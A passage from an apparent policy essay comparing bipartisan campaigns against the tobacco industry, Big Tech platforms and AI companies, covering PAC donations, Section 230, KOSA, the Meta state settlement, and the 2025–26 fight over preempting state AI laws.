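Donations from other industries can help separate these motives. According to the Federal Election Commission's *PAC Contributions to Candidates in Non Election Years*, corporate PACs of every kind gave 45% of their House and Senate money to Republicans in 1993 and 75% in 1995. The share from tobacco PACs rose from 47% to about 75%. Myers blamed this change on the tobacco industry's strategy, but corporate PACs as a whole made the same shift.

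In soft money, however, tobacco favored Republicans more than the oil and financial industries did. Between January 1995 and September 1996, Republicans received 84% of tobacco's soft money, just over 70% of oil's and 61% of finance's, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tobacco PACs also continued to favor Republicans more than other corporate PACs did. Republicans' share of all corporate PAC money fell back to about two-thirds in 1997 and stayed there in the odd-numbered years through 2003. Their share of tobacco PAC money was above 70% in each of the next three full cycles. The tobacco share fell to 66% after the Democrats won Congress in 2006, so the companies still gave some weight to who held power. But it rose again in 2009–10, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House.

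California provides another check because power changed hands there on a different schedule. *Shifting Allegiances* found that Republicans' share of tobacco money in the state rose from 41% in 1991–92 to 56% in 1995 and early 1996. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 1999) reported that the industry had been favoring whichever party was in power. But in 1997–98 the industry gave Republicans 81%, although Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature. The Republican share fell to 58% in the next cycle, so the heavy tilt toward the party did not last.

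The realignment of the South is a third possible cause. Tobacco companies had always supported members from tobacco-growing districts, and many of those districts were replacing Democrats with Republicans. Of the nine Republicans on the 1995 list of top recipients, four had first won their seats in November 1994. A company that kept giving to whoever represented tobacco farmers would have become a more Republican donor without changing its strategy. But the realignment can't explain the soft money, which went to party committees, or what happened in California.

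The 1994 election therefore probably explains when the PAC money moved, and the conflict with Democrats helps explain why so much of it stayed. The dates alone can't show how much each cause contributed. The donations also don't show that the companies bought Republican votes. *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (2017) finds that members' general views on business and regulation explain the industry's success in Congress better than its PAC money does. Many Republicans would have opposed the FDA's plans even without the donations, so cigarette companies had good reason to support them.

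### How a bill against cigarette companies became a tax bill

For forty years tobacco companies had won every lawsuit against them, according to the PBS series Frontline. In June 1997, facing lawsuits from the states, they agreed to pay $368 billion and accept limits on advertising. In return they wanted protection from future lawsuits, which only Congress could grant. Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, asked John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, to produce a bill. The committee approved it 19 to 1.

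McCain's bill was much harsher than the companies' deal. It raised the price to $516 billion and gave the FDA more authority than the companies had expected. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* reports that it also replaced immunity with an $8 billion annual cap on the industry's lawsuit payments, which the Senate later removed. The companies said the bill would bankrupt them and withdrew their support.

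The tobacco companies' withdrawal changed the argument. They had previously offered to pay voluntarily, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco* explains, but now Congress would have to make them pay through a charge of $1.10 on every pack. A charge that Congress imposes on cigarettes is a tax, and the industry called it one in its advertisements, which did not try to make people like cigarette companies. Most accounts put the cost of the campaign at $40 million or $50 million, though McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million, according to the Congressional Record (1998). Time reported that the industry had successfully recast the bill as "a Big Government, big-spending, tax-hiking mess".

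Many Republicans were slow to accept this argument. Early in the debate, John Ashcroft of Missouri proposed removing the tax increase, and the Senate rejected his proposal by 72 votes to 26. All 26 supporters were Republicans, but they made up fewer than half of the party's senators, according to a news report reposted on Rave.ca.

According to a press report quoted in a complaint to the FEC, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who ran the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, told a closed meeting of Republican senators that the industry would run television advertisements supporting those who voted to kill the bill. He also advised Lott that voters would not punish the party for killing it. In the game-theory model, McConnell was offering his colleagues a reward for deserting the alliance against the industry and assuring them they would face no penalty.

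On 17 June 1998 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate on the tobacco bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Fourteen Republicans joined 43 Democrats in the majority, and nearly all of the opponents were Republicans. *Campaign Cash at Work* (1998), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the bill, had compared senators' ten earlier votes on it with their tobacco donations. The 34 senators who sided most often with the industry had received an average of $21,309 from tobacco PACs over five years, against $3,075 for the 40 who sided with it least. This gap would exist even if companies only gave to senators who already agreed with them.

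In November 1998, 46 states then signed a settlement with cigarette makers that did not need the Senate's approval. It was worth $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* gives the same figure. Attorneys general of both parties signed, as they later did with Purdue. Cigarette makers raised prices to cover the cost, so smokers paid more without the Senate having to vote for a tax.

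### What the donations did not change

The Cook Political Report, a newsletter that analyzes elections, wrote in 1998 that the public hated tobacco companies but that the bill's defeat was unlikely to affect that year's elections. Both could be true because a Republican voter could despise Philip Morris and still oppose a new tax, and the party's leaders were signaling to voters where the party stood on the tax. This is an especially clear case of left and right blaming the same companies without agreeing on a remedy.

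Some Republicans in Congress supported regulating tobacco despite the industry's donations to their party. In 2002, a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco had 127 sponsors in the House. Its lead sponsors were Greg Ganske, an Iowa Republican, and two Democrats, Waxman and John Dingell. Ohio's Mike DeWine, another Republican, introduced a similar bill in the Senate with Ted Kennedy.

Congress finally passed such a law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009. Democratic senators and their independent allies supported it by 56 votes to 1. Republican senators also supported it, by 23 to 16, even though more than 70% of the industry's PAC money was going to their party. The House approved the final version by 307 to 97, with Republicans casting most of the votes against.

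Votes in Congress are only indirect evidence about voters, because a senator may support a bill that the party's voters dislike. Nor does general hatred of tobacco companies prove that Democrats and Republicans hated them equally. The record does rule out the strongest form of the protection prediction, which is that when a party is allied with an industry, every attempt to regulate that industry becomes a party-line vote.

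### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, also supported the 2009 law. It had fought Kessler's rules until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000. But in a 1999 presentation, the company had already called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*. Losses in court and public hostility had made its old approach expensive.

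At first Philip Morris favored regulatory bills by Tom Davis and Bill Frist, two Republicans who had each led one of their party's congressional campaign committees. Health groups opposed both bills as too weak. The sponsors of Davis's bill had received an average of $12,707 from the industry over four years, compared with $613 for sponsors of the stronger House bill, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The law that passed in 2009 grew out of later negotiations between that group and Philip Morris.

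R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Philip Morris supported. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand. Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller companies to win its customers, and a large company could more easily afford to get new products approved. Philip Morris had other motives, including its reputation and a wish for predictable rules, but its rivals had good reason to think the law would help it more than them.

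The companies' donations differed too. In 2009–10 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, gave 32% of its PAC money to Democrats, Reynolds gave 9%, and Lorillard gave 54%. Lorillard's main product was Newport, a menthol brand popular with Black smokers, and the new law banned other flavors in cigarettes but not menthol. By 2014 Lorillard strongly favored Republicans, yet it still gave to half of all Black members of Congress, according to Florida Bulldog (2015). Treating "the industry" as a single group can therefore be misleading when its companies want different rules, as it can with AI companies that fund opposing sides in elections.

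Health groups disagreed about whether to accept Philip Morris's help. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society supported the law, which gave the FDA authority over cigarettes after more than a decade of failed attempts. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article in PLOS Medicine, argued that they had conceded too much. The law requires the FDA to consider whether a new rule is technically achievable and whether it might create a black market, so companies have grounds to challenge almost any rule in court. It also preempts state standards for tobacco products. States had required cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry was blocking federal action, and the article warned that preemption would prevent similar experiments.

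The critics were right that these terms suited Philip Morris, but the company may have supported the law because it feared a stricter one. The law also left states free to tax cigarettes, restrict their sale and ban smoking in public places. Supporters gave up some possible future rules in return for a federal regulator, and in 2009 they could not know whether a tougher bill would get 60 votes in the Senate.

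## Big Tech platforms, accused by each side of different wrongs

Critics in both parties accused cigarette makers of selling a deadly product and lying about it. Both parties have also attacked Big Tech platforms, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Twitter, but for years they did so for different reasons.

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before two Senate committees. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked Zuckerberg if he would say which hotel he had slept in the night before. Zuckerberg said no, and Durbin replied that this was what privacy was about. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked about political bias. One of his examples was Facebook's temporary removal of a page supporting Chick-fil-A,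 a restaurant chain whose president opposed same-sex marriage.

### Censorship, monopoly and children

Conservatives mainly accused the platforms of censorship, saying that liberal employees removed or hid conservative posts. The complaints intensified in October 2020, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, and in January 2021, when Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Many Democrats shared the suspicion. In a 2018 Pew survey, 85% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats thought it likely that social media companies censored political views they disliked.

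The evidence of deliberate bias is mixed. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found in a 2024 Nature paper that Twitter suspended users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election about four times as often as users who had shared pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump users also shared far more links to unreliable news sites, even when politically balanced panels rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced much of the gap.

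On the left, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2019 to break up Amazon, Google and Facebook. Others on the left objected to how much the companies knew about their users, or blamed them for spreading Russian propaganda in 2016 and falsehoods about vaccines later. A platform that removes more posts to satisfy critics of disinformation gives critics of censorship more to complain about. The two sides agreed more easily about monopoly, since conservatives also feared companies big enough to silence people. The federal antitrust cases against Google and Facebook began under Trump in 2020 and continued under Biden.

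The two sides came to agree most about the platforms' effects on children. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research, including a slide that said Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. She testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The two senators later wrote the Kids Online Safety Act together.

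### Section 230 and two opposite complaints

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards and so acted as a publisher. Another court had already cleared its rival CompuServe, which did not review what users posted. Together the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to remove that reason. It forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts and protects a platform that removes material in good faith.

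Republicans came to dislike the law because it let platforms remove too much, while Democrats disliked it because it let platforms leave harmful posts up without being liable for them. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed removing the largest platforms' immunity unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) every two years that their moderation was politically neutral. In 2021 Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed removing immunity from platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency.

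Suppose that during a pandemic, a platform's algorithm starts recommending a post that says a vaccine makes women infertile. If both bills were law, the company would risk a lawsuit under Klobuchar's if it let the algorithm keep recommending the post. If it took the post down, it would risk losing its immunity under Hawley's if the FTC decided that it treated conservatives' posts more harshly than others.

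Politicians could hide this disagreement by calling for repeal. Biden told the *New York Times* in January 2020 that Section 230 should be revoked, and Trump was soon demanding the same. But repeal would probably disappoint both sides. Platforms liable for defamatory posts would have a strong reason to delete more, when conservatives wanted them to delete less. Platforms could also still carry most of the false statements about vaccines that liberals wanted removed, because most such statements are legal. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him by large majorities.

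Congress has made one significant change to the law, which addressed a complaint that both parties shared. In 2018 it voted 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate to remove immunity from websites that knowingly helped sex traffickers.

Conservatives had less success with their complaints about censorship. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit what platforms could remove. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts in 2024, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its feed. Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* describes a later agreement that restrains three federal agencies instead of the companies. It bars the agencies from threatening platforms to make them suppress protected speech. The agreement settled a lawsuit over alleged pressure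 from the Biden administration, and it covers only the accounts of the people and states that sued.

### What Congress passed and what it didn't

Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote the American Innovation and Choice Online Act to turn the monopoly complaint into law. The bill would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products, as when Amazon ranks its own goods above a competitor's. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022.

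The bill then became part of the argument about speech. Some Republicans, including Cruz, hoped it would help conservatives sue platforms that discriminated against them. Four Democratic senators feared the same thing and asked Klobuchar to add protection for content moderation. The industry also lobbied hard against the bill. The bill never reached the Senate floor, and it got no further after its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023.

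The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, came much closer. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up, so its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress, CT Mirror reports.

Almost everyone agrees that children need protecting, but the FTC would have to decide what harms them when enforcing the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Members of each party feared what the other might do with that power. House conservatives worried that a Democratic administration would use it against conservative speech. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the law could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and accused Trump's FTC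 of already targeting transgender children.

In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) explains. Platforms would need only "reasonable policies" on a list of harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the House committee had approved an earlier version on a party-line vote. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to a compromise after Republicans let states keep stricter laws.

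In their *Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), Blackburn and Blumenthal called the bill a "pale imitation" of accountability. By then the main dispute was between a bipartisan group in the Senate and another in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August 2026, and three weeks later the bill's sponsors were still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year. In November, the Senate's annual defense bill included a narrower measure by Hawley and Durbin, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

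Congress acted faster against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Many members feared that the Chinese government could use the app to spy on Americans or influence what they saw. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores. The Senate approved the law 79 to 18 as part of a foreign aid package, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it the following January.

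Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but opposed a ban by 2024, saying it would help Facebook. Once back in office, he repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred most of the American business to a joint venture with mainly American investors, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

| Measure | Main complaint | Support in Congress | Latest status |
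|---|---|---|---|
| Sex trafficking exception to Section 230 | Websites helped traffickers | Senate 97–2 | Law since 2018 |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Monopoly | Senate committee 16–6 | No floor vote |
| TikTok law | Chinese control | Senate 79–18 | Law since 2024; ownership changed in 2026 |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images posted without consent | Senate unanimous, House 409–2 | Law since 2025 |
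| Kids Online Safety Act | Harm to children | Senate 91–3 in 2024 | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 |

### The states and juries against Meta

While Congress argued, critics of the platforms were winning in court. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta had knowingly designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, while assuring parents that the platforms were safe (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta*, 2026).

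This complaint concerns what the company built and said, so it largely avoids Section 230, which covers what users post. Meta still tried to use the law as a defense, but a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal on 10 August 2026 and refused to stop the trial (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026).

Two juries had already found against Meta that spring. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* put the award at more than $6 million. The jury found that both companies were negligent in designing or running their platforms, knew the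 platforms could be dangerous to minors and failed to warn of the danger, according to Education Week (2026). The judge let the verdict stand. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

The money matters less than the precedent, because lawyers chose the Los Angeles case from thousands of similar ones to test the arguments. Neither verdict is much evidence about left and right, because jurors don't represent a party and nobody recorded how they vote.

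The states' trial opened on 18 August in Oakland, led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that internal surveys had found that young users saw harmful content far more often than the company admitted in public. The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature that urged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though few teenagers used it, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*.

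Meta settled in the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rival platforms accept similar payments and limits. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The daily limit drops to one hour if the rivals join. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted that they would, Daily Journal reports, but approved the settlement the same day.

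Attorneys general of both parties described the case in nearly the same terms. Brian Schwalb, the Democratic attorney general of the District of Columbia, said Meta had "intentionally exploited kids for profit" and then lied about it. Kentucky's Russell Coleman, a Republican, said children deserved a childhood "that isn't measured in likes and followers", as quoted in Stateline's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Only Florida, Texas and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement, and Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Republican and Democratic attorneys general accepted Meta's offer together, although they had divided over Purdue's in 2019 almost perfectly by party.

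### Why child safety did better in court than in Congress

A shared accusation clearly helped the states. Kentucky and California could not have run one trial about censorship and disinformation, because they wanted opposite verdicts. In a trial about children, they could use the same documents and witnesses. But the shared accusation can't be the whole explanation, because KOSA was based on much the same accusation and did not become law, despite winning 91 votes in the Senate.

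The remedies differ in how much they leave for someone to decide later. The settlement sets times of day, bans visible counts of "likes" for minors and appoints an auditor. A Republican who distrusts California's government can still know what a two-hour limit means. KOSA's duty of care would let federal officials decide what counts as a reasonable step against depression or an eating disorder, and control of the FTC changes with elections. That discretion revived the old quarrel over speech. The laws that did pass also leave less to interpretation, since they deal with sex trafficking, the ownership of one app, and intimate images published without the consent of the person shown.

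Another possible explanation is that Congress finds it easier to agree on bills the biggest companies can accept, and the votes are consistent with both explanations. The main internet trade association dropped its opposition to the sex trafficking bill after changes to the text. Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act, and the TikTok law threatened their competitor. So the large American platforms didn't fight any of the three federal laws to the end, whereas Meta and Google's trade groups fought both KOSA and the antitrust bill.

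States could also sue without needing 60 votes in the Senate. Meta could block a bill by keeping one chamber of Congress from acting, but to avoid the risk of a verdict it had to persuade many separate attorneys general. As with Purdue and tobacco, every official who signed on brought money to their state.

The settlement has drawbacks for users that critics think its supporters have understated. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that Meta will have to check everyone's age to find the children, and that all minors will face the same limits whatever their needs. Opposition to the House bill has also been hard to place on a left-right scale. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the government may pursue people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign the places where everyone speaks.

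Meta wants the limits to apply to its rivals too. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the arrangement would "only work if all our peers join us", because teenagers move between dozens of apps. Mahoney has a point, but Meta also has a commercial reason to make it. Philip Morris had similar reasons for preferring rules that covered every cigarette company.

### How the companies moved toward Trump

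In a book published during the 2024 campaign, Trump accused Zuckerberg of plotting against him in 2020 and threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal again. After Trump won, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to his inaugural fund. On 7 January 2025 Meta said it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably."

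Two weeks later Zuckerberg, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, who owns X (formerly Twitter), had front-row seats at the inauguration. Common Dreams noted that they sat closer than leaders of Congress. That month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit over its 2021 suspension of Trump's accounts. YouTube later settled a similar suit for $24.5 million, most of it for a new White House ballroom.

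Michael Scherer wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that partisan feelings about technology had been realigning since the inauguration, and that Trump's hostility to AI regulation had "solidified the shift". Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes his argument that Democrats had presented themselves for decades as the party of the digital future. Barack Obama announced his campaign's technology plans at Google's headquarters in 2007. Republicans, by contrast, warned about censorship and centralized power. Scherer wrote that a "sudden Democratic revulsion" toward the industry had now defined the midterm election.

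The revulsion had been building for years. Warren wanted to break up the companies six years before the inauguration, and Biden's administration sued Amazon and Apple and continued the cases against Google and Meta. The inauguration gave Democrats an additional, partisan reason to dislike the companies, because attacking Zuckerberg was now also a way to attack Trump.

Many Democratic leaders still hesitated. An analysis posted on Representative Ted Lieu's website reported that Democratic investigators had sent companies stern letters, but none about the payments to Trump's causes. As late as September 2026, five Democratic pollsters and strategists complained in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) that their party was missing an opportunity. Some Democratic candidates were already attacking Big Tech in their advertisements, but the strategists worried that Republicans such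 as Hawley would take up the issue first in 2028.

### What voters thought before and after

In a 2019 Pew survey, 54% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country, both well below the 2015 figures. In 2020, 82% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats told Pew that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics. By April 2024 the figures were 84% and 74%. The parties had moved closer together, mainly because more Democrats now held this view, and much of that convergence came before the January 2025 inauguration.

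Pew asked about individual executives in early 2025, within two weeks of Trump's inauguration. Zuckerberg was unpopular with both parties: 76% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. Trump had seated him near the front at the inauguration, but that had evidently not won over most Republican voters. About 73% of Republicans but few Democrats had a favorable view of Musk, who had spent more than $250 million helping Trump win. These questions differ from the earlier ones, so the results cannot show how far opinion of the companies moved. But they do suggest that an industry can win over a party's leader faster than it wins over the party's voters.

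By 2026, 62% of swing voters in competitive districts and states trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI, according to a poll by Navigator, a Democratic-aligned research group. Weigel (2026) reports in *The year tech started losing* that candidates of both parties warned voters about new technology that summer, from data centers to cameras that read license plates.

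### Two explanations for the companies' move

Both parties had threatened the companies, Democrats with antitrust cases and Republicans with investigations of censorship. The companies may therefore have moved toward Trump to seek safety with whoever held power, as the protection prediction implies. A simpler explanation is that large companies court every incoming president and would have done the same for Kamala Harris.

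Inaugural donations give some support to each. Microsoft gave $500,000 to Trump's fund in 2017 and the same to Biden's in 2021, so a gift to the new president was routine for the company. But it doubled that amount in 2025, and Meta, which had given nothing to either earlier fund, gave $1 million. Much of what looks like a tech industry strategy, however, was happening across American business, as with tobacco's donations after the 1994 election. Trump's 2025 fund raised about $239 million, more than double the previous record, and its largest donor was a chicken producer, Pilgrim's Pride, which gave $5 million.

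Meta's changes to its content rules are better evidence that the attacks mattered, because dropping its fact-checking program answered the specific complaint that Republicans had been making since 2018. But Meta had also accommodated the previous administration. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not resisting more openly. Meta was probably adjusting its rules to suit whichever party held the presidency.

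Neither reading fits the people who backed Trump before he won. Musk endorsed him in July 2024, as did the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" had already denounced attempts to slow AI. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* treats that manifesto as a declaration of war on risk management and tech ethics. Trump's policies better suited the convictions and investments of men like them, who had less need than Zuckerberg to repair a relationship with him.

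The election probably decided which party the large companies courted, and the earlier attacks influenced what they offered it. If Harris had won, Meta might have offered stricter rules for teenagers. Nobody can test that, but it would explain why Meta could both drop fact-checking in 2025 and accept time limits for children in 2026.

Trump helped the companies, but only in part. He sided with them against state regulation of AI, but the FTC still took Meta to trial in April 2025 to try to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost when a judge ruled in Meta's favor that November. Republican attorneys general also kept suing. On the day Meta settled, Alabama's Steve Marshall said his state would "hold big tech accountable", and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that its case against TikTok would go to trial the following month.

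## How attacks on AI companies spread on the right and the left, 2025 to 2026

The state officials who sued Meta nearly lost much of their power over AI in 2025. Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was steering the ban through the Senate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Other supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China overtake American companies.

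Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz himself voted with the majority.

### How the ban on state AI laws lost

Opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Unions, consumer groups, civil rights groups and religious organizations also opposed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*.

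On the right, the campaign took place partly on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large populist audience. The conservative activist Mike Davis used the show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Missouri senator Josh Hawley promised on the same podcast to get the ban out of the bill. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the ban.

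Opponents of the ban had several arguments, not all of them about AI companies. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the ban would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Governors defended the right of states to make their own laws. Cruz had made the ban a condition of federal grants to satisfy the Senate's budget rules, and advocates warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). A senator from a rural state could therefore oppose the ban just to protect broadband funding.

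Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate, briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices, a concern for Nashville's music industry. Critics said the exemptions were too weak to save Tennessee's laws, and Blackburn backed out. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to remove the ban entirely. Blackburn said the ban could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

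The Senate was far less united than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so four Republicans were enough to remove the ban if every Democrat opposed it. A reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* counted three likely Republican opponents that night. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also thought it had looked likely to survive a few hours earlier. Once the ban was certain to lose, Republicans gained nothing by defending it. The number of Republicans who would have opposed it in a close vote was probably much closer to four than to 53.

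The senators could also remove the ban without agreeing on a single rule for AI companies. Arkansas and California could then each write their own laws, so a conservative could vote for removal without accepting any regulation that a Democrat wanted.

### Preemption after the vote

Republican lawmakers tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Congress also left preemption out of the annual defense bill, and the administration turned to an executive order instead (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026).

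Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, saying that AI companies needed "a central source of approval" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, 2025). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the administration had delayed and revised an earlier draft after objections in Congress, some from Republicans. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, the laws that opponents of Cruz's ban had talked about most.

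Despite the order, state legislators had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, and the administration had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Some of the bills' sponsors were Republicans. In Illinois, both parties voted almost unanimously for a bill that requires developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors.

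Supporters in Congress then began to offer federal regulation in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Prominent members of both parties criticized it. In September a coalition that ranged from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the progressive Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

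By December all three of the main federal AI proposals left stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Preserving state laws is the most lasting success of the left-right alliance against AI companies, but it is a defensive one, since the alliance has repeatedly blocked action in Congress, which is easier than getting Congress to act.

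### Where left and right make the same accusation

Hawley and Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left are among the best-known critics of AI companies. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, caucuses with the Democrats.

Hawley and Sanders give similar warnings about jobs. UnHerd (2025) reported that Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that machines would displace truckers, cashiers and young professionals while "tech barons" grew richer and more powerful. A month later Sanders published a Senate staff report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, more than half of the country's total. Sanders blamed "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades", and named Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and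 Jeff Bezos, as quoted by MeriTalk. He also made the case to conservatives in an article for Fox News.

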